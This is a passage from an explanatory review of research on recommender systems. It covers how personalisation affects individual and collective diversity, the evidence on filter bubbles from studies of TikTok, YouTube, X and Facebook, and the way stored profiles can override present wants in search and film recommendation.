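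Sales of niche products rose, but sales of popular products rose faster. If a hit goes from 100 sales to 150 and a niche product goes from 10 to 11, the niche product's share of their combined sales falls from 9% to 7%. The maker of the niche product may be better off even though collective diversity is lower.

The feedback loop was probably weaker in the experiment than it would be in a full launch. The retailer updated its recommendations every three days using data from the whole website, where most visitors saw no panel, so the algorithm learned mainly from people it hadn't influenced. Pappalardo and colleagues warn of a related problem with platform experiments in general, where the choices of people who get recommendations can also affect the control group.

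### The opposite result at Spotify

In April and May 2019, Spotify ran an experiment on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Each had a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based mainly on each person's music history. Those in the control group got the ten podcasts most popular among people of their gender, age group and country.

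In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) found that personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.90%. Among people who played at least one podcast, the entropy of the categories they listened to was 11.51% lower. A measure of how much listeners differed from one another, which the paper also calls aggregate diversity, was 5.96% higher.

The 11.51% figure compares different sets of people, so it isn't a causal effect. The personalised shelf led 36% more users to try a podcast, and these extra listeners may already have had narrower interests. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either shelf. Their entropy also fell, by 0.070 on a scale where an even split between two categories scores 0.69. This estimate assumes that age, gender and account age capture the differences between these people and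 the extra listeners.

People also listened to very few podcasts. Dividing streams by listeners gives about 1.6 per listener in the control group and 1.5 in the personalised group. Someone who plays a single podcast from one category has an entropy of zero, so part of the drop may simply reflect people playing slightly fewer podcasts each. Podcasts can also carry several category tags, and the personalised picks may have had fewer, which could also have lowered entropy.

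The effects shrank quickly after the experiment. In a later version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues take this to mean that companies can change their systems if personalisation has unwanted effects. But Spotify removed the shelf for a time and then gave everyone the personalised version, so the later data can't show what years of personalised recommendations would do.

The 5.96% increase also needs careful interpretation, because it reflects something closer to D, the differences between people, than to collective diversity. The measure compares each listener's mix of categories with the average mix, so it rises almost automatically when individuals' listening narrows. If half of a group plays only comedy and the other half only news, everyone is far from the average, whereas nobody would be if they all played both equally. Total listening is half comedy and half news in both cases.

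An appendix to the paper has better evidence. The Gini coefficient for each group's 1,000 most-played podcasts was 0.692 in the control group and 0.642 in the personalised group. Personalisation therefore did spread listening more evenly across podcasts, and collective diversity rose.

### What the control groups saw

Holtz and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the retailer's because of the algorithm, the setting and the measure of diversity. The measure can't fully explain the difference, because the Gini coefficient across items rose at the retailer and fell at Spotify.

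The control groups were different too. The retailer's saw no recommendations, while Spotify's saw what amounts to a bestseller list. Fleder and Hosanagar had already simulated both comparisons. The Gini coefficient was 0.85 with a list of the top five sellers and 0.72 with no recommendations. Their basic recommender, at about 0.81, and the discounted version, at about 0.74, both make sales more concentrated than no recommendations would, but less concentrated than a bestseller list.

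This would explain why collective diversity changed in opposite directions even if personalisation works the same way in both cases. It remains a hypothesis, because the companies differed in other ways too. The retailer's algorithm used purchases to recommend more purchases, while Spotify's used music to predict interest in podcasts. Spotify's popularity lists also varied by country, age and gender, so they were less uniform than the single list in the simulation. A proper test would compare no recommendations, popular items and personalised ones on the same platform, which neither experiment did. Lee and Hosanagar considered using popular items as a comparison but decided against it, because such items would be irrelevant on most product pages and no retailer they knew of showed them there.

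The control groups are a less convincing explanation for the fall in individual diversity at Spotify. The eight shoppers in the example lose variety when they stop combining the hit with their own record. But people in Spotify's control group averaged only 1.6 podcasts each, so few of them can have done much combining. A list of ten bestsellers may have covered more subjects than ten podcasts matched to one person's taste.

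### Algorithmic listening on Spotify

Another Spotify study, *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020), covers far more listening per person, with more than 100 million users and about 70 billion plays from July 2019. It represents each song as a vector, and songs that often appear in the same playlists have similar vectors. A person's score is the average similarity between the songs they play and the centre of their listening, so a high score means narrow taste. Unlike entropy, this measure reflects the fact that two Beatles songs have more in common than a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

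For the vast majority of users, the music they chose themselves was more varied than the music they heard through Spotify's playlists and radio stations. Users whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 also moved away from those playlists and towards their own collections. Among equally active users, those with varied taste were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify within a year. Users of the free version with varied taste were up to 35 points more likely to start paying.

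All these findings are observational, and Anderson and colleagues don't claim that recommendations caused the narrower listening. People may turn to a radio station when they want more of the same, and search for themselves when they want something new. The algorithmic listening category also includes charts and playlists that Spotify's editors compile. A station built around one song, or a playlist of a single genre, is narrow by design, whatever effect it has on the listener's other choices.

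Their experiment instead tested how the order of songs affects listening. For a week, Spotify randomly varied the order of songs in seven playlists, each devoted to a decade, for 540,000 users of the free version. One group got the most popular songs first, another got the songs most similar to their own taste first, and a third got an order chosen by a neural network. Ordering by similarity instead of popularity increased plays by 26% among users with narrow taste and by 10% among those with varied taste. Skips also rose, by 3% and 5% respectively.

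The experiment measured plays and skips but not diversity, so it can't show that recommendations narrow anyone's taste. It does show that a company that judges its recommender by the number of plays has the most to gain from giving people with narrow taste more of what they already like. If variety makes people stay longer, which the observational data can't establish, the company could lose subscribers later by doing this.

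### What decides the direction

Collective diversity is likely to fall when recommendations

- come on top of what people find for themselves, instead of replacing a bestseller list;
- rank items by total sales or by the number of shared buyers;
- are persuasive enough to change what people buy as well as what they know about.

It is more likely to rise when recommendations

- replace a list that shows many people the same popular items;
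- deliberately favour less popular items (in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, always suggesting the median seller cut the Gini coefficient from 0.72 to 0.61);
- match items by their attributes instead of their sales, as in two earlier studies that Lee and Hosanagar list;
- reach people who want a change and offer them something less popular. When simulated customers strongly preferred products they hadn't bought recently, the discounted recommender lowered the Gini coefficient by 0.03. The basic one still raised it by 0.05, because it had mostly past hits to offer.

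A recommender's effect on individual diversity depends on what the person would have chosen without it. Someone who always buys from the same department gains variety from almost any suggestion outside it, even if thousands of others get the same suggestion. But a person who would have picked from a broad list loses variety when the recommender replaces that list with items close to their known taste. If a hit replaces most of what people would have chosen, individual and collective diversity both fall.

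## What live platforms show about filter bubbles

The experiments at the retailer and at Spotify measured what people bought and played. Pariser's worry about filter bubbles went further, to what people know and believe. For a recommender to affect that, three things have to happen:

1. Personalisation narrows what a person sees (exposure).
2. The person then reads or watches a narrower range of things (consumption).
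3. This changes the person's opinions or interests (attitudes).

Evidence that a feed is narrow doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind, because any of these steps can fail. Someone whose feed fills with videos against gun control may scroll past them, or may watch every one and still support gun control.

### Why literature reviews disagree

Studies of filter bubbles don't all test the same step. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, examined where 40 empirical papers looked for the bubble. They found three types of study, which correspond closely to exposure, consumption and attitudes:

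| Name | Where researchers look for the bubble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic exposure bubble | The recommendations | The range of topics and political views that two news websites recommended |
| User-behaviour-narrowing bubble | What people click on or watch | The variety of items that simulated users consumed |
| Preference-reinforcement bubble | What people want or believe | The preferences of simulated users under four different algorithms |

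Some papers measure more than one of these. The theory of runaway interests by Jiang and colleagues is among the studies of preferences.

Literature reviews reach different conclusions partly because they define filter bubbles differently. Reviewers reading the same papers will find many filter bubbles if they count narrow recommendations, but few if they look for changed opinions. Reviews also often search for filter bubbles and echo chambers together, which brings in studies of people who seek out like-minded company on their own.

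*Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (2022) found that most studies in its field had ignored personalisation. Many started from chosen videos and followed the recommendations at random, without a viewing history. Such a study can show that YouTube recommends conspiracy videos, but not that it recommends them to a particular person because of what they watched before.

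### Exposure on short-video apps

Short-video apps are a good place to look for narrow exposure, because the app picks nearly everything users see and treats watch time as a sign of interest. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok with automated accounts on simulated phones. Each account searched for one topic, watched the first 25 results, and then went through 200 videos in the main feed. It watched videos on its topic to the end and skipped all others within two seconds. A comparison account skipped every video.

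| Topic | Share of feed, account that watched the topic | Share of feed, account that skipped everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% |

TikTok personalises quickly and strongly. But even though these accounts behaved like people with only one interest, more than half of the videos in their feeds were about other things. The researchers didn't measure how varied those other videos were, so the figures don't show how diverse the feeds were overall.

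To test whether users can get out of a filter bubble, Kaplan and colleagues copied a cooking account's viewing history to several new TikTok accounts, which then responded to cooking videos in different ways. These videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each one "Not Interested". The last figure wasn't significantly different from that of an account with no history of watching cooking videos. But TikTok puts the "Not Interested" button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press, so many people may not know about it.

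Some accounts later went back to watching their old topic. Among those that had only skipped it, the topic returned in 11 of 15 runs. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but their comparison doesn't show that TikTok had kept a record of the old interest, because they compared these accounts with ones that continued to skip the topic. A recommender with no such record would also show more of a topic to someone who had just started watching it. A better comparison would be a new account watching the same topic for the first time.

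The political content TikTok recommends also depends on what the viewer has watched. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts for 27 weeks before and just after the election. Each Democratic or Republican account watched up to 400 videos favouring its party, then spent six days watching what TikTok recommended. Both groups received more content favouring their own side than neutral accounts did.

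But Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the other side. Most of that opposing content attacked Democrats. Popularity, measured by likes, comments and views, didn't explain the difference, and Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't determine the cause. They could classify only the recommendations that had transcripts, about a quarter of the total.

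This study therefore found two separate effects. Filter-bubble theory predicts the extra content from each account's own side, but not the tilt towards one party, since that tilt gave Democratic accounts more of the opposing view.

Automated accounts stick to one interest more than people do, and the evidence from real users is more mixed. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) describes "micro-bubbles" on TikTok, in which a person's feed can be narrow during one session but diverse over a longer period. The longer someone had used TikTok, the fewer likes its recommended videos had. This suggests the app moved people from hits towards niche videos, which could raise collective diversity even if each session was narrow.

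*A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) tracked users of a short-video app for a week. It found that filter bubbles stayed about as common among people who watched at least three videos a day and became more common among those who watched fewer. But it measured a bubble by comparing the number of categories a person had interacted with to the median user's number. Someone who watches two videos a day can't cover many categories, so light use alone could produce this result.

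Filter bubbles seem to depend on both the platform and the user. In *PersonaAct* (2026), AI agents imitating real users saw fewer and fewer kinds of video as they used Bilibili, a Chinese video service. *PersonaAct* also scored how easily two of these personas could escape an established pattern, with higher scores meaning easier escape. On Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, one persona scored 0.29 and the other 0.11. On Kuaishou, a rival app, they scored 0.27 and 0.24. A test with only one persona could have ranked either app as easier to escape, depending on the persona used.

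All these figures may soon be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier TikTok audits were hard to reproduce and their results held only for a short time.

### What viewers choose and what YouTube recommends

A person who watches a lot of far-right videos may be following recommendations or looking for those videos anyway. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) separated the two possibilities with automated accounts that imitated real people. The researchers had the browsing records of 87,988 Americans and selected 125 viewers, most of them from the small group that watched mainly far-right news.

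For each viewer, four accounts watched the same 60 videos that the person had watched, in the same order. YouTube therefore had the same information about all four. Then they separated:

- One account watched the next 60 videos that the real person had gone on to watch.
- One always took the top recommendation beside the current video.
- One picked at random from the recommendations beside the video.
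- One picked at random from the homepage.

The difference between the first account and the others estimates how much the real viewer's choices added to what the recommender would have supplied. If the viewer's videos averaged a partisan score of 0.15 and the top recommendations averaged 0.10, the viewer's choices would account for the extra 0.05.

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people watched. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. For the account that took the top recommendation, each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003. Thirty of them would widen it by about 0.09, on a scale where anything within 0.08 of zero counts as centrist. Another experiment with far-left viewers had similar results.

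YouTube still took people's histories into account. When an account kept watching far-right videos, the recommendations beside them stayed nearly as partisan as before. Earlier audits, in which automated accounts or people followed recommendations by a fixed rule, also found a political slant. The findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. A far-right viewer's recommendations can be more partisan than a centrist's and still be milder than what that viewer would have chosen.

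Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how recommendations respond when someone's interests change. After an account switched from far-right to mainstream videos, the recommendations beside each video took about 30 videos to match those of a centrist viewer. The homepage changed more slowly, especially for accounts with a long far-right history, and still showed a few far-right videos 90 videos later.

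The study has several limits. It measured how partisan the videos were, not how varied they were, so a feed of only mild videos about one subject would count as moderate. Recommendations that the real people followed in earlier years may have shaped their choices, and the method attributes that influence to the viewers themselves. The study covers only desktop use, after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce recommendations of harmful content. The automated accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

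Other research shows that changing recommendations does change what people watch. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and used its real videos and recommendations. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total and manipulated more than 130,000 recommendations. The first experiment was about gun control and the others about the minimum wage.

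In the first three, participants watched an assigned video and then chose each of the next four from a list of four recommendations. In the slanted version, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched, compared with two in the balanced version. If people chose at random, the slanted version would raise the share of chosen videos on the starting side by about 12 percentage points. This is less than the 25-point difference between the lists because anyone who picks an opposing video gets three more opposing videos in the next list.

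The slanted version shifted choices by 12 points among conservatives and by 6 among liberals. Participants also leaned towards their own side whichever version they had, but only by 4 to 5 points more than chance. So the list of options influenced their choices at least as much as their politics did, which seems to conflict with the YouTube results. Part of the explanation may be that participants couldn't always tell from a video's title page which side it took. They also had only four options, whereas a real YouTube user can search, subscribe or arrive from another website.

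### Effects on political attitudes

Liu and colleagues surveyed participants about a week before they used the site and again right after. They combined the answers on gun control or the minimum wage into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In most comparisons, people who got slanted recommendations ended up with the same opinions as people who got balanced ones. Both exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made opinions more conservative, by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

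These changes are small. A shift of 0.04 is equivalent to 16% of people moving one step to the right on every five-point question. The experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04, so they probably didn't miss a large immediate effect. The starting video did influence moderates in some comparisons, which suggests that the survey could detect persuasion where it occurred.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations become steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The series that became more extreme had no detectable extra effect on opinions. The real YouTube recommendations the researchers collected didn't become more extreme, and those that followed extreme videos were slightly milder.

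Experiments on Facebook and Instagram had also found no effect on attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), people used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't detectably change. Other research with Meta found that posts from like-minded sources were common on Facebook but didn't polarise people. According to Liu and colleagues, personalisation explained some of these posts but not most of them.

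The chronological-feed experiment had only tested switching the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement, that tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

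| | Chronological users who kept it | Chronological users who switched | Algorithmic users who kept it | Algorithmic users who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

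Turning the algorithm on moved people towards more conservative positions, but turning it off made no significant difference. A small sample can't explain the second result, because that half of the experiment had about three times as many participants. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed gave answers close to those of people who had used it all along. This is consistent with the algorithm having a lasting effect early on, although the two groups also differed in age, education and other ways.

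Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effect lasts because people follow accounts the algorithm has shown them and continue to see those accounts in a chronological feed. This would also explain the Facebook and Instagram results, since people may already have followed such accounts before the experiment began. But it is probably only part of the explanation, because the algorithm led fewer than 4% of people to start following conservative accounts. Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to an algorithmic one. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age and education, but not for traits such as a desire for control.

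The X experiment is good evidence that a feed algorithm can change political opinions. It is weaker evidence for filter bubbles, because many of the algorithm's changes to the feed were the same for everyone. The algorithm cut posts from news organisations by more than half and raised the share of conservative content among political posts for both Democrats and other users. For Democrats, this share rose from 5.4% to 9.3%, so they saw more of the opposing side than in a chronological feed. The algorithm also favoured political activists on the user's own side, which is closer to a filter bubble. The changes in opinion seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

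The experiment had no effect on which party people supported, or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other. Another experiment on X did change affective polarisation, by using a browser extension to move posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democracy up or down the feed. In 2018, polarisation fell when other researchers paid people to leave Facebook entirely. Neither result isolates the effect of personalisation, because the first experiment changed the amount of hostile content people saw and the second removed friends, news and advertising along with the algorithm.

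### Slow and rare effects

The experiment by Liu and colleagues may have been too short to detect radicalization, because people use YouTube for years and a small change repeated every week could add up. The researchers accept that they can't rule this out, but reply that short exposure often changes opinions in other experiments. They reviewed a decade of persuasion experiments in the journal *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, whereas their own participants watched for 23 minutes on average. In one of the other studies, videos lasting less than a minute changed views on immigration and welfare.

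The comparison is weaker than it looks because it uses total time spent watching political videos, which was similar in both groups, rather than the difference in what they watched. A shift of 12 percentage points over four choices means that the slanted version replaced about half a video per person, and only a quarter of one for liberals. An experiment that compares people who saw a persuasive video with people who didn't has a much larger contrast, even if the video lasts one minute. The results therefore show that a modest change in the mix of recommendations has little immediate effect, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when everything a person watches changes.

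Rare effects are harder still to detect. Suppose slanted recommendations moved one person in a hundred halfway across the opinion scale and had no effect on anyone else. The average would rise by 0.005, a quarter of the smallest effect that the experiments could reliably find. Liu and colleagues looked for differences by age, education, political interest and YouTube use, and found none, but a vulnerable minority might not share any of these traits. The researchers had trouble recruiting as many participants as they did, and they warn that controlled experiments may never be able to detect smaller effects.

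Studies that follow real people for longer fill part of this gap. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite records covering many months that show no average rise in the amount of radical content people watch on YouTube. This is evidence against a slow drift in consumption for most users, though not for everyone, and the records don't measure opinions. The X experiment lasted seven weeks and found changes in opinion. We can't conclude that its length explains the difference from the YouTube experiments, because the platform, the topics and the type of change also differed.

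### What surveys can add

Surveys can reach people who have used a platform for years. Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026), in *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, questioned 451 Romanian Facebook users in the spring of 2025, before an election. More than half had been on Facebook for over ten years. The questionnaire covered how aware respondents were of the algorithm, how diverse they thought their sources were, how far their feed confirmed their beliefs, and how repetitively they engaged with posts.

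The paper concludes that knowing about the algorithm doesn't protect people from a filter bubble. Its abstract describes the largest group of users as young people who are highly aware of the algorithm but have strong confirmation bias, a tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe.

The paper's tables contradict this description. The researchers scaled all scores so that the sample average is zero, and the highly aware group scored nearly two standard deviations above average on repetitive engagement. If this were the largest group, with 52% of participants, the others would have to score far below average to balance it, and they don't. The numbers fit only if the highly aware group is the smallest one, with about 7% of participants, or roughly 33 people.

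Those people also scored high on all four subjects, including the diversity of their sources. They may be aware, biased and widely read at the same time, or they may tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content.

Even with a larger group, this kind of survey couldn't test any of the three steps. It collected people's impressions of their feeds only once and didn't record the feeds themselves. The answers would look the same whether people with strong opinions got one-sided feeds because of what they clicked on or one-sided feeds had strengthened their opinions. The respondents also selected themselves, and of the 6,625 people who opened the survey, fewer than 7% finished it. The survey can show how people perceive their own feeds, which could help researchers decide whose actual feeds to record.

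## How a stored profile overrides present wants in search and recommendation

Even a varied feed can fail to match what a person wants now. For example, someone who buys thrillers every month may want a picture book for a niece, but the bookshop's front page offers ten more thrillers. The profile accurately describes the customer's usual purchases but not what they want today. Search engines are good for studying this failure because users type a request, which researchers can compare with the results the profile moved up the list.

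### What a profile adds to a short query

Profiles can help a lot when the same words mean different things to different people. Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2009), in *Potential for Personalization*, give the example of "CHI", which could refer to an investment fund, Chicago, the energy that acupuncturists try to balance, or computer-human interaction. For 699 queries, they asked people to rate how relevant at least 40 results per query were to them. The ratings differed greatly, even between people with nearly the same goal, such as finding "key papers" or "important papers" in one field.

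Suppose three people type "CHI" and each wants a different page. A list scores 1 for a person if the page they want comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/3 if it comes third. The best shared list averages (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or about 0.61, while a separate list for each person would score 1. Teevan and colleagues call this kind of gap the potential for personalisation. Their personalised search system closed part of it, and people clicked on its results more often.

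Nearly everyone who types "Google" wants the same homepage, so there is no gap to close. Dou, Song and Wen (2007), in *A Large-scale Evaluation and Analysis of Personalized Search Strategies*, distinguish the two cases with click entropy, which is Shannon entropy applied to the clicks on a single query:

click entropy(q) = −Σ P(p|q) log₂ P(p|q)

P(p|q) is the share of all clicks for query q that went to page p. If everyone clicks the same page, the entropy is 0 bits. An entropy of 2.5 bits requires clicks on at least six pages.

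A query can have high click entropy without being ambiguous, because one person researching a topic may open several pages. Low entropy may just reflect a lack of data. More than 65% of the queries that Dou and colleagues studied had an entropy below 0.5, and many of those were each entered by a single user who clicked on one page.

### Old searches and new ones

Dou and colleagues used 12 days of records from Microsoft's MSN search engine in August 2006, covering 10,000 American users. They built profiles from the first 11 days and tested them on the last. For each test query, they took the engine's top 50 results, reranked them by a personal score, and merged the two rankings. A method did well if it moved up the pages the person had clicked on.

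The tests used two kinds of evidence about the user. A click record contains the pages the person chose the last time they typed the same query. An interest profile contains weights for 67 topics, learned from the pages the person has clicked, and is used to move up results on matching topics. One interest profile used the person's whole history, another used only earlier queries in the same session, and the third combined the two, with 30% of the weight on the history and 70% on the session.

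This table shows how each method changed the ranking score compared with ordinary search. The last two columns leave out queries where the person clicked only on the top result, since no new ranking could improve those.

| Method | All queries | Queries the user had typed before | Queries new to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click record | +1.4% | +30.1% | 0% |
| Long-term interests | −3.9% | +5.0% | −4.1% |
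| Session interests | −3.9% | −0.3% | −5.0% |
| Mix of both | −1.3% | +0.4% | −1.5% |

The long-term profile helped when people repeated earlier searches but did harm when they wanted something new. Dou and colleagues describe a sports fan who searches for "office", probably to get help with Microsoft's software, and gets pages about sport. A click record can't cause this error because it applies only to requests the person has made before. An interest profile uses evidence from one subject in searches about another, so it can help with a new query, but it can also add irrelevant results.

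The benefit depended heavily on click entropy. Among queries that at least three people had typed, the click record improved rankings by 23.7% when entropy was 2.5 bits or more. When it was below 0.5, the best method gained 0.37%, which wasn't statistically significant. All three interest profiles made results worse when entropy was below 1.5. The long-term profile helped between 1.5 and 2.5 but did harm above 2.5, and Dou and colleagues couldn't explain why.

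The long-term profile worked better as users accumulated up to about 70 past queries, but became more erratic beyond 80, probably because more of the history was unrelated to the current search. A profile built from the current session should catch a new need sooner, but only about 30% of sessions contained more than one query, so there was often no earlier query to learn from. Combining the two profiles did less damage than using either alone. Dou and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which recent history helped most with new queries, while the whole history helped with recurring ones. Its best results came from using only past searches related to the current one.

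The test was somewhat biased against personalisation. People had clicked on results in the original ranking, and they tend to click near the top, so a method got no credit for promoting a better page that the user never noticed. The researchers also call their interest profiles rough. The losses therefore don't show that every interest profile does harm. The contrast between old and new queries is more reliable, because people saw the original ranking in both cases.

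### A shop search that can ignore the history

If personalisation helps some queries and harms others, a search engine could try to predict which ones it will help. Teevan, Dumais and Liebling (2008) built models to do this in *To Personalize or Not to Personalize*, using features of the query, its results and people's past interactions with the query.

In *A Zero Attention Model for Personalized Product Search*, Ai, Hill and colleagues (2019) set two conditions for a profile to be useful, after studying an online shop's search records. The query must lead to varied purchases, and the individual's preferences must differ from those of the whole group. Searches for an exact product fail the first condition. Searches for "mouthwash" meet it, because shoppers buy many different products, but fail the second. These shoppers seem to have no strong personal preferences, and many take a best-seller.

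Whether a profile helps also depends on how the purchases relate to the query. Someone who likes a brand's baby products may not want its baby shampoo when searching for "shampoo for men". A basic personalised search adds the same user vector to every query, so the baby products count in full. A better one gives each past purchase i a relevance score f(i) for the current query and then weights it by

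exp(f(i)) / Σ exp(f(j))

where the sum covers all past purchases. The irrelevant ones now count for less than the relevant ones. But the weights always add up to 1, so a customer who has bought nothing except baby products still gets a full-strength baby profile.

The zero attention model adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction:

exp(f(i)) / (1 + Σ exp(f(j)))

The 1 in the denominator stands for an extra, empty purchase that can take up most of the weight. Suppose a customer has three past purchases, each with a relevance score of −3. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, their total weight is 0.15 / 1.15, or 0.13, and the query almost entirely determines the results. If one of the purchases is relevant and scores 2 instead, their total weight rises to 0.88.

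The weights of irrelevant purchases add up, though. A hundred purchases that each score −3 would have a total weight of 0.83, so a long irrelevant history can still affect the results unless training pushes the scores lower.

Ai and colleagues tested all three versions on a year of searches by a million sampled customers per product category. They measured how high the purchased product ranked and compared this with its rank in a similar search that didn't use the customer's history.

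| Category | Same profile for every query | Purchases weighted by relevance | Weighted, with the option to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | −0.9% | +1.0% | +2.8% |
| Health and personal care | −0.4% | +2.7% | +4.6% |
| Groceries | +6.1% | +8.5% | +9.5% |

Groceries gained the most because people keep buying the same things. Different customers searching for "chips" buy different flavours, but many buy the flavour they had last time. As with web search, the profile works best when people want the same thing they wanted before.

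The option to ignore the history increased the gains from personalisation in every category, but they were still small outside groceries. The test was fairly easy because it used only past purchases in the category the customer was searching. A profile that also included groceries, books and films would contain many more irrelevant items.

### When the main interest fills the whole list

Profile-based recommendations can also leave out interests that the person still has. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018), written at Netflix, describes someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. A list of ten recommendations might reasonably contain seven romances and three action films, but a recommender optimized to predict the next film accurately may list ten romances.

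A recommender that has only genre data is right most often if it always predicts romance, just as the two-genre feed got the most clicks by showing only the favourite genre.

Real recommenders also know which films are popular within a genre. The chance that a viewer picks a particular film is

P(film) = P(genre) × P(film given genre)

In MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, Steck found that the top film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be picked as the tenth. Suppose a viewer watches 70% romance and 30% action, and the top film in each genre gets 10% of that genre's plays. The top action film then has a probability of 0.3 × 10%, or 3.0%, and the tenth romance has 0.7 × 10% / 2.1, or 3.3%. On these figures, the tenth romance ranks above the top action film whenever romance makes up more than about 68% of viewing, so action disappears from a ten-film list. Ana's interest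 in documentaries fell below the cut-off in the same way.

A recommender can correctly estimate that a viewer's interests split 70/30 and still lose the less frequent interest when it turns those probabilities into a short list. Similarly, the person who watches less on a shared account may find nothing for them.

Steck compares the list with the history using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

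C = Σ p(g) × ln(p(g) / q(g))

Here p(g) is genre g's share of the viewer's history and q(g) is its share of the list. To avoid dividing by zero when a genre is missing, Steck mixes 1% of p into q. For the viewer with the 70/30 history, lists of ten films get these values:

| Romances | Action films | C |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.13 |

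Losing the last action film costs far more than losing the first, so the measure mainly protects interests that are about to disappear. A service can use it to re-rank an existing recommender's output by choosing the list that maximises

(1 − λ) × (total predicted score) − λ × C

When λ is 0, the result is the original list. As λ approaches 1, matching the viewer's proportions matters more. Checking every possible list would take too long, so Steck's method builds the list one film at a time, adding the film that improves the total most.

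Steck tested this on about 10 million MovieLens ratings of four stars or more. The accuracy column shows recall, the share of a user's hidden test films that appeared in the top ten.

| λ | Accuracy | Average C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.465 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

At a moderate setting of λ = 0.5, the mismatch falls by 60% and accuracy by only 5%, but at 0.99 accuracy falls by more than half. Accuracy here means predicting films that people had already rated, and nobody was shown the new lists. Viewers might like a balanced list more than we would expect from these figures, or they might not notice the difference.

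Calibration can't identify what the viewer wants tonight. If two partners share an account and one watches romances while the other watches action films, a list of seven romances and three action films is better than ten romances, but it is still mostly wrong when the second partner watches alone. Steck's formula can give recent films more weight, which helps with a lasting change of taste but not with a choice that varies from evening to evening.

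Steck also warns that a list matching past interests may keep someone in a filter bubble, and suggests including some of every genre in the target. Without that, calibration could add to the narrowing. If a viewer plays a larger share of the romances shown than of the action films, and the service keeps resetting its target to match recent plays, romances take up more and more of the list, as in the feed that copies its own clicks, where a 60/40 preference grew towards 100/0.

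### Behaviour that people wouldn't endorse

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question the assumption made so far that a person's history is a fair record of what they like. They give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest would have preferred to have it taken away.

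Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. An impulsive one moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. If the item doesn't appeal, a reflective one decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective one's benefit as the user's real benefit. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of spending that time on something else.
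- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue, which the paper calls moreishness.

A visit has two phases. While the reflective self wants to be there, it gains v − W per item, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. Once it has had enough, the user stays until an item fails to trigger the impulse, which takes p/(1 − p) further items on average and costs W each time. So

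session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit is below zero, the user doesn't visit at all. Take v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and let the service make its content more and more moreish:

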